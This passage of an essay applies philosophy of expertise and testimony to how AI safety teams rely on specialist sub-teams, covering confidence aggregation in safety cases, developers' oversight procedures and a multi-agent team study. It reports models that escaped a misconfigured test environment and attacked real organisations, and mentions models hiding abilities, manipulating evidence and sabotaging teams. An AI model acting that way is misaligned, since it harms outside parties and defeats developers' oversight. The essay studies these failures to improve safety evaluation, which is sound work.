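When the team can't follow the work, it can still look for evidence about the people who did it. Hardwig described a layperson's trust in an expert as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have her own reasons to think the expert's are good. He proposed five sources of evidence for choosing between rival experts, ranging from an expert's arguments to her track record. A team can use all five before a rival appears, though each can mislead it.

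Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a novice can assess its truth and esoteric if not. Most of a biologist's argument is esoteric to an engineer, but she can still check the arithmetic, count the participants and ask whether the conclusion covers more than the tests did. She can also learn from how the biologist handles criticism. If one expert answers every challenge and the other answers none, Goldman thinks this is some indication that the first has greater expertise, even for a listener who cannot judge the answers. Nobody has challenged the sub-team yet, so the safety team would have to invite a challenge, perhaps by asking a biologist from another department to question the finding for an hour. Listeners should be wary of speed and polish. Goldman cites Scott Brewer's point that an expert's demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in the courts.

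Other experts' agreement supports a finding only if they would have been less likely to agree had it been wrong. A guru's followers add no evidence to what the guru has said, however many they are. Suppose a second biologist reads only the sub-team's summary, and people in that position endorse such summaries 90% of the time whether or not they are correct. Her endorsement leaves the safety team's confidence at 95%. Suppose instead that she repeats part of the testing, and would agree 90% of the time if the finding were right but 30% if it were wrong. Her agreement is then three times as likely if the finding is right, so it raises the odds from 19 to 1 to 57 to 1, or about 98%. The team should therefore ask what each person who agrees has examined.

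Credentials are the easiest evidence to collect. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider basic. A certificate is therefore weak evidence if the examiners are wrong. He cites Robyn Dawes, who found the expertise of mental health professionals doubtful despite their profession's heavy reliance on credentials. Even a sound credential may not cover the question at hand. A doctorate in virology shows that someone can work with viruses, but it is weaker evidence that she can predict what an untrained person would manage with a chatbot's help.

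A generalist can often learn about an expert's interests without any technical knowledge. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of this gap might reflect which drugs the companies chose to study, but it is large enough that a reader should want to know who paid. Interests can also distort sincere opinions, so even an honest sub-team can be biased. Goldman worries most about biases that affect a whole field, because the colleagues a novice would consult share them. The same could happen in a company whose employees all gain from a release, and asking three of them instead of one would do little to correct the bias.

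Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice who cannot judge an expert's claim when the expert makes it may be able to judge it later. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right probably has special knowledge or a special method. Records can also show how often experts are right when they state a given level of confidence. If the sub-team has said "95%" about 20 questions that were later settled, and was right about 16, the safety team should treat its next 95% as closer to 80%.

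Many safety findings are never settled in this way. Suppose the sub-team has wrongly cleared ten earlier models, each with a 2% chance of causing a visible incident within a year. The chance of no incident would still be 82% (0.98¹⁰), so a clean record barely distinguishes good biologists from bad ones. The team would learn more from predictions it can check within weeks, such as how a group of novices will score on a laboratory exercise.

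### Fields where only experts can recognise an expert

In some fields, a novice cannot judge experts by their track record. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field obvious if an ordinary adult can tell whether its experts succeed. For example, people who know nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic has fixed the car. Nguyen calls a field subtle if only someone with training can tell good results from bad. Nguyen, who is untrained in number theory, cannot tell a good proof in that field from machine-generated nonsense.

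An outsider can still have grounds to trust a subtle field if it is linked to an obvious one. For example, nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors work. Philip Kitcher called this indirect calibration. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no test that outsiders can use and no link to a field that has one. He suggests morality and aesthetics as likely examples. He calls a field a swamp if such tests and links exist but are hard for outsiders to use. High-end finance before the mortgage crash may have been a swamp.

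Most people can see that vaccines work, which gives outsiders a reason to trust what virologists say about viruses. The biology sub-team is asking whether a test score predicts what a novice could do with a model's help. That question has few good tests, and the success of vaccines is little help in answering it. If the safety team trusts the sub-team's finding because the biologists are respected virologists, it is relying on a reputation earned in a field where claims are easier to test.

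Nguyen argues that expert advice can be useful on an island, because most people who want it are neither complete novices nor complete experts. He is rejecting the view of some philosophers that only people who don't need the advice can identify the experts. In one of his examples, an adviser keeps raising arguments that a student had missed but, after thinking them over, finds better than his own. The student can reasonably conclude that the adviser knows more. A safety team can judge a sub-team in the same way if at least one of the team's members has some training in the field. The team will probably learn more from one colleague with half the sub-team's knowledge than from ten with none.

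Someone with partial expertise whose judgement is slightly off will tend to choose experts who share the fault, and their advice will then reinforce it. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without laziness or bad faith. Something similar could happen if one biologist recruited the whole sub-team and also picked the person who checks its work. The safety team can reduce the risk by having someone else choose the checker.

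*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* raises a more general objection to relying on evidence of this kind. It criticises Goldman and his successors, agreeing that a novice has no hope of settling the technical issue directly but questioning whether assessing the experts instead can reliably lead to a better justified judgement. This is a serious worry for a member of the public with an evening and a search engine. A safety team is better placed, because it can question its biologists for weeks, see their files and hire someone to repeat part of the work.

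### Whether a team must share its reasons

Sharing reasons can mean that a team's members all have the same reasons, or that they tell other people what their reasons are. A sub-team can more easily do without having the same reasons than without telling other people what they are.

In *Do Collaborators in Science Need to Agree?* (2019), Dang argues that a group of scientists can be justified in asserting a claim while its members disagree about the reasons for it, as long as that disagreement is itself justified. She thinks philosophers have put too much emphasis on agreement, and that a group gains from keeping several perspectives on the evidence.

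Dang applies this to research that combines several methods, with an example from social science. She cites a book by Amy Poteete, Marco Janssen and Elinor Ostrom on how people manage shared resources such as fisheries and forests. Researchers in this area have used field studies, laboratory experiments and computer simulations. Suppose three of them jointly report that users of a shared resource can often prevent its overuse without an outside authority. The fieldworker believes this because she has seen villages do it, and the experimenter because participants cooperated more once they could talk to each other. The modeller relies on simulations and considers the villages unrepresentative. If each has a defensible view of which evidence matters most, forcing them to agree on one justification would gain nothing and might hide two useful lines of evidence.

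The main difficulty is that people can agree on a conclusion even when their majority views on the points behind it count against it. Suppose the model is above the risk threshold only if its instructions are accurate, a novice could follow them, and nothing as good is available elsewhere. Three biologists conclude that the model is below the threshold. The first thinks the instructions are inaccurate, the second doubts that a novice could follow them, and the third suspects that something as good is available elsewhere. Each accepts the other two points.

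| | Accurate? | Usable by a novice? | Unavailable elsewhere? | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First biologist | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second biologist | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third biologist | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The biologists all agree that the model is below the threshold, but on every point that matters, most of them take the view that implies it is dangerous. Anyone who combined the majority's answers would conclude that the model is above the threshold.

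Dang could reply that the group is justified only if its disagreement is justified. If each biologist has studied one of the three points closely and is the only one entitled to an opinion on it, the unanimous verdict is very well supported. But each may instead be guessing about a point that the other two understand better. The safety team cannot tell which is true without seeing the separate reasons, and a report of only "95%, unanimous" omits them. Dang (2023) makes a related complaint in *Minority Reports*, that groups without a consensus can hide the underlying justifications and lines of evidence when they publish the majority's view instead. So the biologists can disagree about why the model is below the threshold, as long as they tell the safety team.

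How much they need to pass on depends on what the finding is for. Lackey criticised the oncologist who passed on a colleague's diagnosis, and she makes the same complaint about Smith, a NASA manager. He tells a congressional committee that a failed O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, but is only repeating what a co-worker told him that morning. Bird and Hills compare him with Jones, an engineer who advises a committee against using O-rings in a new kind of nuclear plant and mentions Challenger as an example, also on her colleagues' word. They see nothing wrong with what Jones does, because Challenger is incidental to her advice, whereas Smith was called to use his expertise on the question he answered second-hand. They add that science could not function if experts never repeated what they had only been told.

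By this standard, the safety team can cite many routine results without knowing the reasons behind them. But the decision to release the model depends on the biology finding, so whoever signs the risk report should be able to explain the main reasons for that finding, or at least bring in someone who can.

### A proof that rested on an unfinished manuscript

Even very able experts can fail at this kind of reliance. Mathematicians use finite groups to describe symmetry, and all finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups. Its proof is roughly 10,000 pages long, and about 100 mathematicians wrote parts of it.

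In the early 1980s Daniel Gorenstein, who had done much to coordinate the work, announced that the proof was complete, but the part on quasithin groups, a class of relatively small groups that needed separate treatment, was unfinished. Geoffrey Mason had taken on this part and written about 800 pages, but he had neither completed the manuscript nor published it. Gorenstein trusted that Mason had dealt with the case. Other group theorists relied on Gorenstein's announcement, and mathematicians in other fields used the theorem in their own proofs because the group theorists said it was true.

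Most of Goldman's evidence would have reassured an outsider. The people involved had outstanding credentials and records, and almost every specialist agreed with them. But few of those specialists had examined the quasithin case, so they were mostly repeating the announcement. The useful warning was that nobody could point to a published proof of this part, which an outsider could understand without knowing any group theory. Jean-Pierre Serre, an eminent mathematician who had not worked on the classification, recalled in a 2003 interview that he had asked specialists about it for years. They told him that an incomplete manuscript existed and that this was not a gap, only something nobody had written up, but Serre could not see the difference.

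For the group theorists, this dependence was translucent, because they had the training to read Mason's manuscript and find what was missing. Yet for years most of them carried on as though someone had dealt with it. A safety team can make the same mistake if it concludes that someone has inspected its biologists' work because the work is open to inspection.

Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, after about seven years of work on the quasithin case, when they published their own proof in two volumes of more than 1,200 pages. Aschbacher admitted that in the 1990s he had often called the classification a theorem while knowing that, formally, it was not one yet. The original list of groups turned out to be correct, but for some twenty years the people relying on it had less support for it than most of them realised.

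### What to record before using a finding

A safety team can guard against some of these failures by writing down what its reliance rests on before it puts a finding into a safety case. It should do this before anyone objects, while it has no dispute to win. For the biology finding, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| The exact claim and what the tests left out | Below the threshold, 95%. The tests covered planning and written troubleshooting, but no hands-on steps |
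| What people outside the sub-team have checked | An engineer rescored 20 of the 200 answers and found no mistakes |
| What they have not checked, and why | The choice of tasks, because nobody else on the team has the expertise |
| The main reasons, and who disputes them | Two biologists think the instructions are inaccurate. The third thinks they are accurate but easy to find elsewhere |
| Who else agrees, and what they looked at | One consultant, who read only the summary |
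| Interests | All three biologists work for the company, and the consultant hopes for more work from it |
| Track record on questions since settled | Right on 7 of 9 predictions of how novices would score |
| Unfinished work, and who will finish it | One test still needs a second scorer, and no one has taken this on |
| What would change the finding | Evidence that novices usually fail at a step the tests left out |

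None of these entries shows that the model is dangerous, and a team with this record could reasonably keep using the finding for small internal decisions. It should hesitate to use 95% for a public release, because the engineer's check covers only the scoring, the consultant's agreement adds almost nothing, and the biologists' record on a related kind of question is closer to 78%. The team could use the next week to have a biologist with no stake in the release assess the choice of tasks, starting with the hands-on steps that the tests left out.

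## Whether AI safety teams can rely on their sub-teams

To call the model safe enough to release, the safety team needs not only the biology finding but also findings about cyberattacks, the model's own behaviour, the safeguards around it and how quickly the company would notice trouble. Each comes from different specialists. The team has little choice but to rely on them all, though it has weaker grounds for doing so than Hardwig's physicists had. Small doubts about each finding also add up when the conclusion depends on all of them.

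### Who tests, who criticises and who signs

The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents explaining how they reach conclusions about safety. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers tests of what its models can do and how they tend to behave, and the measures that protect them from theft and misuse. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other staff then look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. Anthropic also aims for the staff who attack its own safeguards to become better at finding ways round them than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting such weaknesses.

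OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, gives a central role to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that this framework was still the foundation of its approach, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that by August the company was preparing a new version. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, to existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) said that research leaders for three areas of risk all report to the head of safety, so on either account different specialists cover different risks.

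| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Study each danger | In-house subject experts, who also draft the Risk Report | Specialists in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in AI self-improvement |
| Criticise or advise | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards |
| Decide | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy | The company's leadership, which can reject the group's advice |
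| Oversee | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board | The board's Safety and Security Committee |

The decision-makers are further from the evidence than anyone on a safety team. They rely on a report whose drafters rely on specialists, who may rely on outside firms, and reasons can get lost at each step. Anthropic's procedure offers some protection, because the internal criticism goes to the decision-makers, the board and the trust along with the report. A board member learns much more from reading that one biologist disputed the choice of tests than from reading only "95%".

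In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend that companies also appoint challengers, first internal and then external, whose only task is to find flaws in the safety case. They expect the people who write a safety case to reason towards the conclusion they want. Challengers with the opposite aim should cancel out much of that bias, as prosecution and defence lawyers do in court. This puts Hallsson and Kappel's idea into practice. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system whose outside reviewers discovered that it might launch by accident. One person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

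### How doubt adds up

Suppose the case for releasing the model needs five findings:

1. The model is below the biology threshold.
2. It is below the threshold for cyberattacks.
3. It did not hide its abilities from the people testing it.
4. The safeguards stop the kinds of misuse it could help with.
5. The company would notice serious misuse quickly and could cut off access.

Each of the five sub-teams reports 95% confidence in its finding. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five findings are right is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so the probability that at least one is wrong is about 0.23.

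The errors may not be independent. If no two findings can be wrong at once, the five 5% doubts add up to 25%, and the probability that all the findings are right is 0.75. If the findings are either all right or all wrong, it is 0.95. Every other pattern gives a probability between these limits. Barrett and colleagues use the lower limit, which they call the "sum of doubts", a term they take from Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building safety cases. They say that it is exact when the doubts are independent, but this is a slip. Independent errors sometimes coincide, so the probability in that case is 0.77.

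The 0.77 is the probability that every premise of the argument is true, not the probability that the model is safe. If the safeguards are weak but the model cannot help anyone make a weapon, the fourth finding is wrong and there may still be no biological harm. But if any premise is false, the company has lost its stated grounds for release, even if no harm follows.

Shared errors raise the chance that all five findings are right towards 0.95, but only if each 95% figure is sound. A shared bias is a reason to doubt all five figures at once. If general optimism in the company means that each finding is only 85% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 0.44 with independent errors and could be as low as 0.25 otherwise.

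Shared errors also do more damage when one finding is a backup for another. Suppose the team would be satisfied about biological misuse if either the first or the fourth finding were right. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 99.75% (1 − 0.05²). If both depend on the same mistaken assumption about what novices find difficult, that chance can fall to 95%, which is no better than with one finding alone.

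### Why a precise total can mislead

Barrett and colleagues apply these methods to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim is that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This requires monitoring that detects the attack within one day, a procedure that updates the safety case within five more, and a shutdown within another day. Four further claims explain why the evidence and these three steps are enough. The confidence figures, which are invented for illustration, are 60%, 90% and 80% for the three steps, with some doubt about the other four claims. Multiplying all seven figures gives about 20%. The other method adds up the doubts, which total more than 100% and so leave no confidence.

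To reach 95% confidence in this fragment, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts. The fragment is a small piece of a full safety case, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in claims about how people and institutions will behave. For the safety team to reach 95% overall, it would need about 99% confidence in each of its five findings.

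Barrett and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the exact totals. The figures for the parts are often judgements about future events, and another assessor might reach different ones. The simple formulas treat every part as necessary and equally important. Multiplying also assumes that the parts are independent, although several may depend on the same staff, budget and research.

A thorough argument can also score lower than a vague one. If the biologists split their finding into four explicit steps and admit a little doubt about each, their overall confidence may fall below the 95% they would have given without thinking about the steps. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to correct for this by hand, but that reintroduces subjective judgement.

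As a partial remedy, Barrett and colleagues suggest replacing the experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured way of collecting and combining expert estimates, with language models. They argue that this would make the estimates easier to reproduce. It would not by itself make them more accurate, because a model can give the same poor estimate every time.

They still think the exercise is worthwhile because it makes people look for weak points. The safety team can treat 0.77 as a warning that five reassuring findings can still leave the overall conclusion in doubt. It would be a mistake to set a minimum of 0.75 and approve the release because 0.77 is above it.

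When doubts accumulate, it is often better to change the argument so that it no longer depends on the weakest finding. Anthropic did something like this in February 2026, after deciding that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted on its policy page that ruling the threshold out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so that its case did not rest solely on those assessments. The report was still Anthropic's own work, so it shared any bias that comes from the employer, but it addressed a different question and could still be right if the threshold decision was wrong.

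### How much reliance is reasonable

Safety teams have good reasons to rely on their sub-teams. In-house specialists have skills the generalists lack, and they can test a model with its safeguards switched off, read the raw results and question the people who trained it. If the generalists hired a second group of specialists, such as biologists, to repeat the work, agreement between the groups would be evidence, but the generalists would still depend on specialists whose work they could not check.

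Even so, a safety team has less reason for confidence than people in a mature science or an established branch of engineering. Engineers who certify car electronics or aircraft software can follow standards that specify how much checking each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues noted in 2025 that no such standard existed for the most advanced AI, so each developer had to decide for itself how much checking was enough.

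The tests are also hard to interpret. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not find the right way to draw it out, which researchers call a failure of elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques. It thought there was a low risk that it had seriously underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps. Those tests are now old, but they show that a capable sub-team can report that a model is "below the threshold" partly because the sub-team did not try hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

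Specialists in this field also get little feedback, since few judgements about thresholds are ever shown to be right or wrong. Anthropic's policy helps a little by requiring each Risk Report to include a review of whether some earlier decisions still seem reasonable given later information. This review can expose poor reasoning, but it cannot show whether a model that Anthropic judged to be below a threshold really was.

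All the sub-teams also have the same employer. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and their success should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. In-house biologists could hardly meet that standard, and the same conflicts of interest matter just as much when a safety team decides how far to trust a colleague.

Sub-teams may also have far less time than Hardwig's physicists, who spent years on their result. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model called Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Speed was sensible there, because delaying a warning could have done harm. Speed is more worrying when the conclusion is reassuring. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round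 of evaluations three days late and said that the extra time had improved them. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

Poor elicitation, the employer's interest and a shortage of time all tend to make a model look safer than it is. The safety team should therefore be quicker to rely on its biologists when they report a danger than when they report none. A finding of "cannot rule out" also needs less support than one of "below the threshold", since one strong result or one serious doubt may be enough. Some people join safety teams out of worry about AI and may see danger too readily, but an unnecessary safeguard is usually easier to undo than a release.

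### Four developers and one contractor

In 2026, several AI developers discovered that they had all relied on the same specialist security firm, Irregular, to test their models without checking its test setup well enough. In some of Irregular's tests, a model tries to break into the network of an invented company and find hidden information. The test machines should have had no internet connection, and the models were told there was none. But the connection was open, and some models attacked real organisations as if these were part of the exercise. In one scenario, the invented company happened to share its name with a real web domain.

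Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were all involved in incidents during Irregular's tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. OpenAI's account (2026) also describes a separate incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was another separate incident. Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026) is the main source for Meta's case. Google confirmed its involvement after a report in the Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* gives Google's explanation. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* appeared in August.

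| Party | When it spoke publicly | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July 2026 | A "misunderstanding" with Irregular left the connection open. Models reached three real organisations. Both companies could have checked more carefully |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Irregular told it about the problem on 29 July. The cause was a misconfigured test environment, and the model did not use a sophisticated method to get out |
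| Meta | 5 August | A configuration error gave its model internet access, and the model exploited a weakness in an outside service |
| Google | 18 September | Its model reached three companies in May but stopped each time it recognised a real system. It did no damage, so Google saw no need to announce it |
| Irregular | August and September | All the disclosures concern one underlying issue, which it has fixed. It has no evidence that anyone breached its customers' own systems |

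These five accounts agree on the main point, that the tests had internet access they should not have had. But they are not all independent, because OpenAI based part of its account on Irregular's investigation. Anthropic went through its own records with Irregular and was also discussing a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of three incidents in three different scenarios. Irregular may mean only the scenario with the shared name, since its post concentrates on that one. It is also unclear whether the list of affected customers is complete. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that in early August the firm would not say whether other clients had the same problem. The Record's *Irregular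 faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the firm's later post did not give the total number of incidents. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) mentions a fourth incident at Anthropic but does not say who ran the test, so it may have nothing to do with Irregular.

The developers also draw different lessons. Anthropic says it will approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Google says its model acted appropriately, although outside observers told reporters that breaking into real companies was a serious failure of containment whatever the model did next. The observers' argument is stronger. A model that stops when it recognises a real system is better than one that carries on, but the developer had relied on the test environment to keep the model from facing that choice.

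The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dates from April, and neither company noticed it for about three months. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that had reached real organisations. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Checking a small sample would probably have missed such rare incidents. If Anthropic had read 1,000 of its runs at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six.

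Carefully testing the internet connections before the evaluations began would have been a much easier check, and Anthropic says it could have exposed the problem. Its engineers could have done this, so their dependence on Irregular was translucent on this point, and the failure resembles the mathematicians' unread manuscript more than a biologist's obscure mistake. A misunderstanding about who has closed a connection can last as long as each side thinks the matter is settled. Semafor quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who calls keeping models offline during tests a matter of "basic control measures". It also reports, from an unnamed source, that Irregular has since cut off internet access completely until it has a new way to contain the models.

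The failure mainly concerned containment rather than the models' scores. It still matters to a safety team, because a test that ran under different conditions from those in its report may not have measured what was reported.

One mistake by the shared tester was enough to put all four developers in this position, whereas four different testers would each have had to make a separate mistake. When several competent companies trust the same firm, their trust is therefore weak evidence that the firm is reliable, unless at least one of them has checked its work. Goldman makes the same point about a guru and his followers.

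When developers share a specialist, one customer's discovery can also help the rest. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. Irregular says it notified all the affected developers before the end of July. But this only works if someone looks for problems and the contractor passes on what they find.

The safety team should therefore write down which of its five findings depend on the same outside firm, software or small group of people. If one contractor ran both the cyber and biology tests, a single flaw in its test environment could undermine both findings, so someone at the company should check that environment directly.

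### Sub-teams made up of AI agents

Some of the specialists that safety teams rely on may soon be AI systems. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence if AI systems come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, because the systems might manipulate the evidence. A more ordinary question is whether a group of AI agents can make good use of its most knowledgeable member.

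*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of language models. In the main experiments, four models with no assigned roles each answered a problem, discussed it for four rounds and answered again. The majority's final answer counted as the team's. The researchers compared teams that were told which member was the expert, teams that were not, and the expert working alone.

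In one task, the models ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, with NASA's ranking as the answer key. In one version, a single model received the expert information. The team's error was 79% larger than the expert's own when the other models did not know who had the information and 82% larger when they did, which is no real difference given the uncertainty in both figures. In a similar task about surviving at sea, the team's error was 56% and 59% larger, respectively. In an election task built like the pilot-hiring experiment, where the members had to combine scattered facts, naming the expert seemed to help somewhat, and the excess error fell from 99% to 74%.

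The conversations suggest that naming the expert did so little because teams compromised instead of deferring. In the Moon task, one expert explained that a portable heater should stay low on the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled the temperature. Another model praised these points, then proposed eighth place as a compromise. In the Moon and election tasks, teams did worse when non-experts offered more such compromises and when experts gave way, and better when non-experts deferred. The sea task showed the same tendencies, but too weakly to be statistically significant. The disadvantage also grew as team size increased from two to four to eight.

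This gives limited support to Zagzebski's replacement model, because the non-experts would have done better to adopt the expert's ranking and ignore their own opinions. Lackey could reply that they were just bad at weighing evidence. Someone who knows that a colleague has the expert information should give that colleague's answer almost all the weight, far more than splitting the difference would.

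The second set of experiments used stronger models and 100 questions from each of five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The last column shows how often at least one member had the right answer, which is the score a team would get if it always followed a member who was right.

| Test | Best single model | Team not told who was the expert | Team told who was the expert | At least one member right |
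|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues say that teams fell short of their experts by 6.3% to 41.1% even when they knew who the expert was, but in their own figures that range comes from teams that did not know. It also compares those teams with the last column, which no real member achieved. For teams that did know, the same calculation gives shortfalls of about 4% to 24%, and those teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests. The teams that did not know finished within two points of the best single model on every test except MATH-500, and with only 100 questions per test, gaps that small are weak evidence of a difference.

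In practice, however, nobody can tell a team which member is best placed to answer each new question. The results for teams without that information are therefore the better guide to ordinary use, and those teams did no better than their best member.

The habit of compromise also helped against sabotage. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's result was hardly worse. A team that always deferred to one member could be badly harmed if that member were the saboteur. Pappu and colleagues did not test a saboteur whom the others believed to be the expert, which is the case a safety team should worry about most.

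No people took part in these experiments. The contrast with human teams comes from earlier studies, in which people matched their expert's performance once they knew who the expert was. So the results give no reason to think that a human safety team would average its biologists' finding with its engineers' guesses. The models in the ranking tasks were small and are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The expert in those tasks also had the information behind the answer key. A biology sub-team has only its own tests and judgement, so a colleague may be right to give its finding less than full weight.

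Pappu and colleagues recommend giving AI agents explicit roles and keeping people in charge of important decisions. A safety team that uses agents for biology work could also record each agent's answer before the discussion and compare it with the group's final answer. If the agent with the most relevant information first said that the model was above the threshold, but the group settled on "slightly below", a human biologist should read that agent's reasons before anyone uses the group's answer.

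## How much an objection should lower confidence

The safety team must now decide how far below 95% the outside biologist's objection about the missing steps should move its confidence. The team can calculate part of the answer, but only once it knows what she is objecting to, because some objections don't affect the probability.

### What the reviewer disagrees with

Weinberger and Bradley (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Non-Factual Disagreement in Science* that scientists from different fields often don't know which claim they disagree about. Philosophers who write about disagreement usually assume that both sides do know. Scientists may disagree without noticing, or notice but be unable to say what they disagree about. Researchers pick up assumptions about good method during their training and rarely state them, so a dispute about how to study something can look like a dispute about the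 thing itself.

In one of their examples, which is close to a safety finding, molecular biologists and conventional plant breeders appeared to disagree about whether genetically modified crops were safe, but much of the disagreement was about details of method. Institutional interests and values also played a part. Even these neighbouring fields differed over method, so the safety team should not assume that two biologists agree on what makes a good test.

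A dispute in economics shows how such people can get stuck. Some physicists model money like the energy that gas molecules exchange when they collide, with the total staying fixed. Their models reproduce features of the real distribution of wealth. Economists object that growth and credit change the total. The physicists know this, but they accept the simplification because it lets them use powerful mathematics. The reviewer might similarly tell the sub-team that real attackers don't sit written tests. The team should ask the biologists whether they allowed for that when they arrived at 95%, because the objection adds little if they did but exposes a serious fault if they forgot.

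Sometimes the two sides are answering different questions. Weinberger and Bradley borrow an example from Spirtes and Scheines, who consider whether lowering cholesterol reduces the risk of heart disease. One kind of cholesterol raises the risk and another lowers it, so the answer depends on which kind falls. "Could the model help a novice?" is just as unclear if nobody has said whether a novice may have a biology degree. If the sub-team is 95% confident about people with no training and the reviewer is 35% confident about graduates, they might agree completely. Averaging their figures would answer neither question. Weinberger and Bradley similarly say that in disputes over frameworks there may be "no principled way" to split the difference.

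The safety team can sort objections into five kinds:

| What the objection concerns | What the reviewer might say | Who can answer it | What happens to the 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Twelve answers have the wrong score | The sub-team, or an engineer who rescores them | The sub-team recalculates it |
| Method | The tests skip the hands-on steps | Biologists, including outside ones, and people who train novices | It falls, by an amount that depends on the reviewer |
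| Inference | A model that fails a written test might still help in a laboratory | Biologists for the science, and anyone careful for the logic | It falls, as for method |
| Meaning of a term | A novice could have a biology degree | Whoever wrote the threshold | The sub-team gives a figure for each meaning |
| Acceptable risk | A 5% chance is too high | The company's leadership | Nothing |

The sub-team's expertise covers most of the first three rows, but people outside the sub-team also have relevant expertise. Weinberger and Bradley describe fieldwork by MacLeod and Nersessian in a laboratory where mathematical modellers and experimental biologists tried to work together. The biologists could not judge whether the modellers' simplifications were sound. The modellers underestimated how much unwritten skill an experiment takes, and some built models that needed results nobody could obtain.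 People who test AI models with written questions could easily make the same mistake about hands-on work, and someone who teaches laboratory technique may judge that work better than a virologist.

Expertise in biology gives the sub-team no special authority over the last two rows, which concern what the company meant by "novice" and how much risk the public should bear. A reviewer who accepts the 95% and still opposes the release disagrees only about what to do, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats separately from disagreement about belief. If the team lowered its figure to satisfy her, it would misreport both the evidence and her opinion. Her objection is about the harm a wrong decision would do, which matters for the release decision but not for the probability.

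Asking both sides to state their assumptions may not show the team which kind of objection it faces. Weinberger and Bradley examine a long argument among epidemiologists over whether a principle about cause and effect is an assumption or a theorem. Both sides were experts on method and set out their positions explicitly, yet the source of the dispute stayed obscure. Weinberger and Bradley trace it to different ideas about how closely a model should follow particular experiments. They also warn mediators against attributing a dispute to a grand difference of principle, because people often cite principles to defend positions they hold for more ordinary reasons. A safety team would make this mistake if it decided that the reviewer was "just more cautious" and looked no further.

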